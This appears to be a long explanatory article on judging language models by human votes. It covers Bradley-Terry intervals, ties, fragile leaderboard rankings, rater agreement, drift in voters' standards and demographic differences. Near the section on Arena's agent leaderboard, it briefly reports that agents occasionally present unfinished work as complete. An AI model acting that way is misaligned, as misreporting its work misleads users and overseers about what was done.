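Overlapping score intervals can also mislead. Ash leads Birch by 8 points. If the errors in their scores are independent, the interval for that lead is plus or minus √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 points, which just excludes zero. The best way to find out whether one model is better than another is to calculate an interval for the difference between their scores.

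A leaderboard can look more certain than it is, partly because it ranks many models. If each of 427 models had its own 95% interval, we would expect about 21 of the intervals to miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues proposed wider intervals that cover all the models at once.

The other is checking the results repeatedly. A standard interval is designed for a single look at the data, but people check leaderboards as the votes come in. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false result about the ranks in 30% to 51% of runs. The simulation used scores on a fixed set of test questions, but the same problem affects votes. Anyone who announces a winner the first time two intervals stop overlapping will be wrong more often than the stated 5%.

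### One strength for each model

Bradley-Terry assumes that one number is enough to describe a model, but the gap between two models can change with the mix of prompts, even if the models stay the same. Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts but only 40% of letter-writing prompts. If the prompts are split evenly, A wins 55% of the time and leads by 35 rating points. If 80% are about coding, A wins 64% of the time and leads by 100 points.

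The mix of prompts does change, as it did when Arena began counting votes from converted direct chats and warned that scores might shift slightly. Separate rankings for different kinds of prompt help limit this effect. Arena's expert board, launched in November 2025, uses the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning, and Arena says it separates models more sharply. But narrower categories get fewer votes, so their intervals are wider.

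Strengths on a single scale also can't form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Votes could form one if raters value different things in different pairings. A statistical test found no significant inconsistency of this kind in the Michigan data, and many of the triples that the rankings put out of order may just reflect pairs with too few votes.

### Votes that aren't independent

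The interval formulas above treat votes as independent. But one person may vote many times, and a person who likes long answers will probably like them every time.

The usual correction for this multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of votes per person and r is the correlation between votes by the same person. If 1,000 people cast ten votes each on a pair of models and r is 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large. The interval for 10,000 votes then widens from plus or minus 7 points to almost plus or minus 10.

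The effect can be much larger with a small group of paid raters. If each person casts 2,400 votes on the same pair, a correlation of 0.01 between votes from the same person would make the true interval five times as wide as the one the simple formula gives. Hiring more raters would help far more than asking the same people for more votes.

### What a tie means

Arena's standard method counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls the two models' scores together. That makes sense if a tie means the models are equally good, but it may often mean only that the prompt was easy, since two models of very different ability can both name the capital of France.

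Tang and colleagues found that 30% to 40% of the votes in their three datasets were ties. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts than on the rest, and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how likely a tie was. When the researchers stopped updating ratings after ties, predictions of the votes improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the test still included ties.

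These are small gains, and the best rule for handling ties depends on what the score is for. If a third of someone's requests are so easy that any model can handle them, a better model helps that person less, and counting ties as half a win reflects that. Leaving ties out shows how the models compare when people can tell them apart.

Statisticians have also built models that predict ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, published in 1967, a rater declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. The chance of a win becomes

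P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ − bⱼ − t)))

where t is the threshold. One threshold for all pairs means that closely matched models should tie most often, which is the pattern Tang and colleagues failed to find.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, let the threshold vary between pairs of models. They tested this on 1,374,996 Arena comparisons of 129 models. Ties made up 20.4% of the comparisons, well below Tang's figure, possibly because the two teams treated "both are bad" votes differently. With a single threshold, the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair was 103.5. With 20 extra numbers to describe each model's ties, the error fell to 16.8.

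Some of that improvement came from fitting noise. On comparisons the program hadn't used, adding ten numbers per model cut the error from 67.4 to 32.1, but adding 20 cut it only to 66.4. Ameli and colleagues also report a reduction of two orders of magnitude, but that is for each model's overall chance of winning, losing or tying, not for individual pairs.

The better tie models hardly changed the rankings. Across 30 versions of the statistics, any two rankings put at least 98% of model pairs in the same order, and the top models barely changed position. A tie model is useful for predicting how often two models will tie, but a simpler rule is enough for a leaderboard.

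Ties can still affect the size of the gaps over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked pairs of unchanged models on Arena. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But across all the pairs, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

Suppose a model wins 60% of decisive votes, and the organiser counts "both are bad" as a tie. If total ties rise from 30% to 38% of votes, the model's lead shrinks from 49 Elo points to 43, although neither model has changed. Comparisons between years are safer using decisive votes alone.

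### How two votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes they could delete to change a leaderboard's top model. Because there are far too many combinations of votes to try them all, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores to confirm the change.

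| Data | Votes or games deleted | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, ranked by score | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, ranked by intervals | 29 of 57,477 | 0.05% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena's image-question board | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top two models in the Arena data were both versions of GPT-4. In the two deleted votes, the second-ranked model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect in a Bradley-Terry fit. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its estimated strength down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

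Those deletions were the worst possible ones. When Huang and colleagues instead deleted 1% of the Arena votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1% at random, it stayed the same in 97% of trials. The result mostly shows that the top two models were almost level, so a reader who treated them as tied would not have been misled when they swapped places.

Using intervals raised the number of votes needed from 2 to 29, which is still very few. Any rule that sorts models into tied and not tied has a cut-off, and a small change can move a nearby model across it.

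MT-bench's ranking was much more robust. The researchers suggest this may be because it has 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters. It also compared only six models, so fewer close rivals could overtake the leader. The Arena votes in the study are old, and the site now has many more. Extra votes make each score more precise, but the order at the top will stay fragile as long as the leading models are only a few points apart.

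### What a published result should state

A reader can't interpret "preferred 60% of the time" without knowing how the developer arrived at the number. A published result should give:

- the opponents, including their exact versions and settings, and the number of votes against each
- the prompts, including who wrote them, what they were about and which ones the organiser removed
- the number of wins, losses, ties and "both are bad" votes, and the rule for counting ties
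- the number of votes and the number of people who cast them
- the confidence interval and how the organiser calculated it
- the typical length of each model's answers, so that readers can see whether the winner simply wrote more

Developers should disclose how many versions of a model they tested before choosing one to publish, and leaderboards should say whether they adjusted the scores for style.

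A good report of the invented result at the start of this section might read: "We compared models A and B on 100 work emails, using prompts from 100 office staff who each voted once. A won 45 comparisons, lost 30 and tied 25, with no 'both are bad' votes. With ties counted as half a win, A's win rate was 57.5%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 66%. The median answer was 210 words for A and 140 for B." The interval includes 50%, so the two models may be equally good. A's median answer was also one and a half times as long as B's.

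## What human votes capture that automated metrics miss

Organisers collect human votes because people react to qualities in an answer that nobody knows how to put in an answer key. Votes are slow to collect and their results are uncertain, while a program can grade thousands of answers in minutes.

### What people notice

Someone choosing between two answers may consider:

- whether the answer deals with what they meant, even if they worded the request badly
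- whether it has enough detail to act on
- whether they can follow it
- whether the tone suits the occasion
- whether it is tactful, for instance when it has to correct them
- whether the model remembers earlier requests and fixes its mistakes as the conversation goes on

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) used prompts such as a request to make "I need you to stop parking in my space" friendlier. A neighbour could tell at once whether the new sentence would calm things down or start an argument, but word overlap can't measure that.

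A vote doesn't record which quality decided it, so researchers sometimes ask voters for their reasons. In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025), people spoke to pairs of models, read the replies and explained their choices. They mentioned the level of detail in 31% of explanations, and accuracy and how human the model seemed in 11% each. Some people liked human traits, while others preferred replies acknowledging that a model couldn't have opinions. GPT-4o did best on the fixed benchmarks, but people most liked Llama 3 8B, a small open model. People don't always know what swayed them, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what decides votes.

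### Summaries trained on votes

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave early evidence that human votes contain information ROUGE lacks. The experiment used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. Paid raters made the comparisons used to train a reward model, and the researchers later released 64,832 of them.

Raters then compared the models' summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred those of the vote-trained model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, won 43% of the time.

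The vote-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which can include more information. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about five percentage points, but a larger vote-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size. Raters also scored summaries separately for coverage, accuracy and coherence. The vote-trained models did better on all three, most of all on coverage, which extra length would help.

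ROUGE scores matched the raters' choices in about 57% of pairs when both summaries came from models trained by imitation. For pairs from the model trained on human votes, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. ROUGE could therefore help a little in sorting weaker summaries but not in choosing between better ones.

Stiennon's team also tried optimizing for ROUGE. They generated several summaries of each post, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score and asked raters to judge it. Generating more summaries soon stopped improving the ratings, and the best result was well below what the same procedure achieved with a reward model.

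Swapping two people's roles in a summary leaves nearly all its words unchanged, so word overlap misses the error, as it did with the wrong time for the Tokyo call. The larger reward model scored the original summary higher than one with the roles swapped 97.2% of the time. That result is not due to the votes alone, because the model had already learned a lot about language before it was trained on them.

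### A small model that people preferred to GPT-3

OpenAI next applied the method to general requests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank models' answers. They used the examples and rankings to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, then tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training.

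The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 received examples of how to follow instructions. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word, so InstructGPT probably won many comparisons just by doing what the customer asked. It more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. When answers were supposed to use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

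After training on votes, the models did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, a test of everyday inference and a test of French-to-English translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training reduced these losses considerably without making the contractors like the answers less. A developer who looked only at those four tests would have thought the training had damaged the model.

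The researchers also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public benchmark tasks. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that public benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

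Like NVIDIA's annotators, the contractors had to guess what the people who wrote the prompts wanted, a problem that Arena avoids.

### Prompts from real users

Arena's visitors also ask questions that a benchmark designer would be unlikely to think of. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* gives the example of a visitor who asked about a rail incident. A track team had reported "Clear on Main", which in railway jargon meant the team was still on the main line but the rest of its section was clear. The controller then sent a train down the main line. The visitor asked which communication problems and biases might have contributed, a question with no single right answer.

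LMArena uses a language model to pick the 5.5% of prompts that count towards its expert leaderboard. The model reads each prompt without the answers. An older category, Hard, includes the prompts that meet at least six of seven criteria, such as complexity and specificity, which is about a third of them.

LMArena compared the score range of the top 30 models in each category. It used the same number of votes for each category because a smaller sample can spread the scores out by chance.

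| Prompts | Range of top 30 scores | Expected win rate of first over thirtieth |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56 points | 58% |
| Hard | 66 points | 59% |
| Expert | 84 points | 62% |

Individual models can differ much more between general and expert prompts. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, in December 2025 xAI's Grok 4.1 was five points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompts, but Opus was 105 points ahead on expert ones. Those gaps correspond to a win rate for Opus of about half on general prompts and about 65% on expert ones. The median reasoning model gained 15 points on expert prompts, while the median non-reasoning model lost 9.

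Nobody checks whether the people who write these prompts are experts. The wider range shows only that voters favoured some models more consistently, which could come from shared tastes or from better judgement.

LMArena therefore compared its expert ranking with that of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work that relies on expert annotation. The two rankings largely agreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 swapped places, but they were only four points apart on Arena. The comparison is loose because LMArena didn't know which version of Claude Opus 4.1 OpenAI had tested. On Arena's list of six, the version that reasons before answering ranked first and the ordinary version ranked fourth.

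### How closely benchmarks follow votes

Human votes would add little if benchmarks ranked models in the same order. Researchers often check this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reduced benchmark results to eight underlying skills. The average of the eight had a rank correlation of 0.73 with Arena's ranking of 13 models. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports the same figure for its own votes on ten models.

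Some skills followed the votes much more closely than others. *From Benchmarks to Skills* attributes the weaker links to the prompts, which seldom test some skills, rather than to voters failing to notice those skills. Benchmarks can therefore measure skills that votes miss because Arena visitors rarely ask models to use them.

Schaeffer and colleagues are more optimistic about benchmarks. They paid annotators to compare four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples, with at least three people judging each one. Most of the 160 benchmarks correlated strongly with these judgements. Language assistance, the category that includes the note about the parking space, was an exception, as was open question answering. Human ratings on safety tended to fall as benchmark scores rose.

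With only four models, even a correlation of 0.9 could easily be chance. The models also differed mainly in size, and larger models tend to do better at most things, so many unrelated measures would rise together.

Votes and benchmarks may disagree because their prompts differ, rather than because their judges do. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The resulting ranking differed from the one on OSWorld, a benchmark with a fixed set of computer tasks. The researchers divided 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's. The two groups produced different rankings, although people had judged both.

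Some of the benefit of votes therefore comes from the new tasks that users bring, and automated metrics could gain the same benefit on tasks that a program can grade. Votes also reflect behavior that is harder to grade automatically. In *Computer Agent Arena*, correctness influenced preferences most, but people also gave agents credit for recovering from errors and for asking a question when an instruction was unclear.

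### What people can't tell by reading

The main objection to votes is that people usually cast them before using the answer, so a vote records an impression of a program or plan that may still fail later. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), voters picked the correct response only 74% of the time, even when the question had one right answer.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared programmers' preferences with their performance. The researchers gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to work through coding tasks. Some had no model, while others had one that completed their code or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers timed the work and treated accepting a suggestion or copying code from the chat as a sign of preference.

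| Model | Change in time per task | Code suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 4.2 |

The programmers liked CodeLlama-34b least, yet they finished tasks faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models'. Benchmark scores predicted how fast programmers worked better than their preferences did, though speed did not rise in proportion to score. In chat, GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b on HumanEval, but programmers were only 8.3% faster with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

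The study is weaker evidence against side-by-side votes than it may seem, because each programmer used only one model and so nobody compared two answers. The difference in acceptance rates between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance, and so could the time programmers saved with CodeLlama-34b compared with working without a model.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test. They showed people a maths or trivia question with two step-by-step plans for solving it, and asked which would help more. Each person then received one of the two plans at random and used it to answer the question with a calculator or web search. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and used plans 4,388 times.

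Skilled people may succeed with a poor plan, so the researchers had to separate the plan's effect from the user's ability. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when using that plan, and γ sets how much skill matters. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, but it compares a person's skill with a question's difficulty instead of comparing two models. A similar formula accounted for how quickly people reached correct answers. For each question, the plan that gave the lower difficulty counted as more helpful.

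People preferred the more helpful plan for 52% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also did about as well with plans they had rejected as with ones they had chosen, so personal differences don't explain the result.

One question gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games and asked for the average number of three-pointers per game. Most people preferred a plan that worked with the totals, but only 30% of those who used it got the right answer on the first try. Everyone who used the other plan, which divided by 15 at the start, succeeded. Balepur and colleagues suspect that people chose the method they knew.

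Each plan had only about seven users on average, so the researchers probably misjudged which plan was more helpful in some pairs, which would pull the results towards 50%. They had also checked the plans by hand, which left few obviously bad ones to reject. But the finding that people did no better with their chosen plans doesn't depend on deciding which plan was more helpful. At least for this kind of task, people's preferences barely predict what will work.

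*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found a similar gap, with studies of perceived productivity giving more positive results than objective measurements.

Arena has itself gone beyond votes for agents, which may work on a task for many steps. Its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, assigns models to sessions at random and measures what happens. Arena started with five signals:

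- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether praise outnumbers complaints
- whether the agent acts on corrections
- how quickly it recovers from failed commands
- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist

These signals need careful design too. The score for acting on corrections originally gave models credit for fixing mistakes but not for avoiding them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the rule in September 2026. The signals also stop when the session ends. Arena found that agents occasionally present unfinished work as complete, and a user who believes them may mark the task as a success.

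### When the impression is the goal

For some requests, the reader's reaction is most of what matters. If someone asks for a joke and laughs, the joke has worked. With other requests, the reader can't fully tell at the time whether the response has served its purpose.

| Request | What a rater can judge by reading | What becomes clear later |
|---|---|---|
| A joke or a bedtime story | Whether they enjoy it | Very little |
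| A friendlier note to a neighbour | Whether it sounds polite | Whether the neighbour moves the car |
| An explanation of fractions | Whether it seems clear | Whether they can solve a new problem |
| A computer program | Whether the code looks sensible | Whether it works on real data |

Votes measure the joke well and the note reasonably well, since the rater can imagine how a neighbour would react. For the explanation and the program, an organiser should also test what happens when people use them. Raters can do some of this testing before they vote, by running the code or, for the note to Tokyo, looking up the time difference.

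But measuring whether answers help people is expensive. Balepur's team spent $4,000 studying only two kinds of question. They also warn that aiming only for what helps people could become paternalistic. Someone who dislikes a good plan may never follow it, so developers still need to know which answers people want to use.

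## How far raters agree, and whose preferences are counted

Two people who read the same pair of answers often vote differently. Arena's data rarely show this, because normally only one visitor votes on each pair. To measure how often people disagree, researchers have to show the same pairs to several raters.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even when the raters have little in common. Suppose Ana and Ben each compare models A and B on 100 prompts, and neither can choose a tie.

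| | Ben picks A | Ben picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana picks A | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Ana picks B | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 75 prompts, so their raw agreement is 75%. But both of them usually pick A, so they would often agree even if neither read the answers. By chance, both would pick A on 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of prompts and both would pick B on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, which adds up to 60%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

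κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of raters, and it still works if some of them skip some pairs. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

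Alpha pools all the raters' verdicts to estimate how often they would disagree by chance. Ana and Ben gave 145 of their 200 verdicts to A, so by chance they would disagree on about 40% of prompts. They disagreed on 25%, which gives an alpha of about 0.38.

Raw agreement and kappa both depend on which pairs the raters see. If one model is so much better that each of two raters picks it 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of pairs by chance. Raw agreement of 84% then gives a kappa of only 0.11, even though the raters disagree on just 16% of pairs.

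### Agreement in practice

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro had six people judge 120 pairs of chatbot answers to set a human standard for automated judges. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories by OpenAI and DeepSeek models. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge comparisons that Arena's visitors had already voted on.

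| Study | Task | Raters | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casu and colleagues | Chatbot answers, all verdicts | Five annotators | – | α = 0.47 |
| Casu and colleagues | Chatbot answers, where both raters picked a winner | Five annotators, two at a time | – | κ = 0.68 on average |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Stories, overall preference | Seven students | 51.9% | α = 0.04 |
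| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Stories, empathy | Seven students | 59.2% | α = 0.19 |
| Chiang and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama 2 13B | Public voter and expert | 72.8% and 77.8% | – |
| Chiang and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama 2 13B | Two experts | 89.8% | – |
| Chiang and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo | Public voter and expert | 73.8% and 83.1% | – |
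| Chiang and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo | Two experts | 79.4% | – |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Casu's annotators could choose a tie, but the students couldn't. Casu's team also recorded each verdict as either a tie or the name of the winning model, which gave seven possible labels for six models. Chance agreement is low with that many labels, and this raises alpha. When they used three labels (first answer, second answer or tie) and gave half credit for a tie against a win, each annotator's chance-corrected agreement with the other four was between 0.30 and 0.41.

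GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons behind the Arena figures, which look the strongest, so raters would often have agreed by chance. If every verdict picked a winner, the published win rates imply chance agreement of 67% to 79%, depending on the raters and the models. One of the four figures for agreement between a public voter and an expert, 72.8%, is no better than chance on that calculation.

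### Why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because somebody was careless, because the answers are nearly equal, or because people want different things.

Carelessness explains some of the gap between Arena's visitors and the Berkeley students. The students checked facts with a search engine and typically spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors. Someone who didn't check the time in the note to Tokyo would miss an error in this way. This explanation fits the Llama comparisons well, but in the GPT-3.5 comparisons, visitors agreed with one of the students more often than the two students agreed with each other.

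Much of the disagreement among Casu's annotators came from answers that were nearly equal in quality. In 63% of the cases where two annotators differed, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. They seldom picked opposite winners. Similar quality probably reduced agreement on the stories too. An earlier study that used the same rating scale included many weaker models, and its averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.27 for the newer stories.

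The story study attributes most of the remaining disagreement to taste. It cites as evidence that the students kept a steady pace, and that six of the seven had overall preferences that closely followed at least one specific quality, such as engagement. The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who has already picked a favourite may give it high marks for everything. The study also cites three pairs on which all seven students agreed, but seven people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 60.

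The students' individual records are better evidence. One student preferred the reasoning model's story 80% of the time, another only 37%. Someone choosing at random within each of 60 pairs would nearly always pick that model's story between 37% and 63% of the time, so at least the first student had a real preference.

When one rater disagrees with the rest, it's often hard to tell whether they were careless or had different preferences. For example, Casu's team left out one of their six annotators, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the other five.

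### What averaging can and can't fix

Averaging works well against random mistakes. Suppose attentive voters prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, and a fifth of all voters click at random. A still wins 74% of the time, and collecting more votes makes the result more certain. The random clicks do shrink A's measured lead, from 241 rating points to 182. The Berkeley data show the same pattern. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama 2 with Arena's visitors 81% of the time, but with the two students 87% and 89% of the time. Averaging doesn't help if careless voters share a habit, such as picking whichever answer looks longer.

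If two answers are equally good, averaging gives a win rate near 50%, which is correct.

When people's tastes differ, an accurate average can be misleading. Suppose 70% of people choose A four times out of five, and the other 30% choose B four times out of five. A's win rate is 62%, the same as if everyone had the same slight preference for A. A million more votes would narrow the confidence interval around 62%, but the win rate still wouldn't show that 30% of people would be better off with B.

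An organiser needs several votes from each person, including some repeated pairs, to tell careless raters from people with unusual tastes. Careless raters will contradict themselves, while those with unusual tastes will disagree with others but stay consistent.

### Voters have become harder to please

People's standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* measured this using Arena votes on unchanged models. The study included models with fixed public weights and dated versions such as gpt-4-0314, and excluded names that a developer could reassign to a newer version. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The study compared each pair only with itself over time, so better models arriving on the site couldn't directly change the result.

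On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, a large change given that these votes averaged 17.1% of the total. The share of votes for a winner fell correspondingly, while ties hardly changed. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from the end of the period would have beaten one from the start about 78% of the time. Voters' standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

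The researchers tested several other explanations:

- **Harder prompts.** On easy, one-message English prompts, the share still rose by 1.30 points a month.
- **Hidden changes to the models.** Among models whose answers had stayed about the same length, it rose by 1.16 points a month.
- **New voters.** Among voters active for at least a month, the same person's share rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived.

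The study identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be everyone in an office. The data contain no prompt text, so prompts could have become harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers also can't tell whether voters began to expect more or just read more closely.

This drift makes it risky to compare absolute verdicts from different times. Suppose 15% of comparisons involving a company's chatbot end in "both are bad" in January, and 25% do in July. If raters' standards rose at the rate seen on Arena, that alone would add about ten points in six months, so the chatbot may be as good as before.

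An organiser can correct for this by keeping some old models in the evaluation and subtracting the change in their results. In a test on 18 unchanged models, this cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The drift for each model was estimated from pairs that didn't include it. The uncorrected figure is still useful for finding out whether people are satisfied now.

Raters' choices between two answers were stable during 2024 but seem to have been less so in 2023. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 percentage points in the first months, when there were few votes, and from December 2023 it stayed four to six points below its starting level. A drop from 67% to 62% would cut a model's lead from 123 rating points to 85. Small differences between Arena scores from different years therefore mean little, even when the same models link the two sets of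 votes.

### Who votes

Arena's designers expected users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. In Arena's January 2024 data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese.

Scale AI has published more detail about the voters on its SEAL Showdown leaderboard. In September 2025, 32% of them were in Asia, 25% in North America, 20% in Europe, 12% in South America and 9% in Africa. About 89% had a college degree, and 57% had an advanced or professional one. Their median age was 31, and only 7% were 55 or older. Almost two-thirds of the prompts were in English.

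People who each made fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95% of the votes, so a few enthusiasts can't dominate the results. But the voters are much younger and more educated than the general public.

### How much groups differ

Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, built a leaderboard called HUMAINE to study these differences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models. Prolific recruited the participants in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each person chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked an overall winner and judged four specific qualities.

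Petrova's team added group adjustments to the difference in strengths in a Bradley-Terry model:

D = (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) + (Gᵢ − Gⱼ) / √3

Here S is a model's overall strength, and G is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. The calculation estimates overall strengths from everyone's votes, which makes the adjustments for small groups less erratic. The team then weighted the adjustments to match census data, so the final ranking should reflect the population better than the raw votes would.

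Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did best with older people. Older people also called ties more often, 12.5% of the time compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

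Some of this movement is probably noise, since many of the lower-ranked models scored too close together to rank reliably. But noise should also affect the rankings by ethnicity, so it's unlikely to explain why age had about twice the effect of ethnicity.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and data up to June 2026, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how people judge. Even so, the DeepSeek models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places lower.

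Both findings can be true because models on leaderboards have similar ratings. Suppose a model would win 50% of its comparisons in one country and 53% in the other. Knowing a voter's country would barely help predict their vote. But a difference of three percentage points corresponds to about 20 rating points, so if neighbouring models are six points apart, the model would rank three places higher in the second country.

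Individuals differ more consistently in how they decide. Prolific sorted votes by whether the winner was better on nearly everything, better on only some qualities, or worse on at least one. People were 2.7 times as likely to repeat their own pattern as chance would predict. Since a vote can be sorted only after someone casts it, these patterns can't predict which model that person will prefer.

At best, Prolific could correctly predict the winner from the conversation about 66% of the time. The wrong predictions could be due to tastes that its measures don't capture, or to raters being inconsistent. The company plans to find out by giving the same people the same comparisons twice.

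### What people say they want

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what people say they want from a model rather than which responses they vote for. They used PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people living in 75 countries wrote short instructions for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

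The people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted unpopular views that they felt models suppressed. Two people could therefore disagree about which of two answers to a question about vaccines was more truthful. About 15% mentioned whether a model should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't.

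Some requests varied by group. With other factors held equal, men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for warmth or friendliness. People with graduate or professional degrees were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11.2 points less likely to ask for politeness. Respondents from Nordic countries were 19.2 points more likely to want a model they could customise.

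Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat these results as leads for future research, because they tested many combinations without a prior hypothesis. Classifying the requests was also subjective. When a second person independently classified a tenth of them, the two sets of classifications agreed with a kappa of 0.49.

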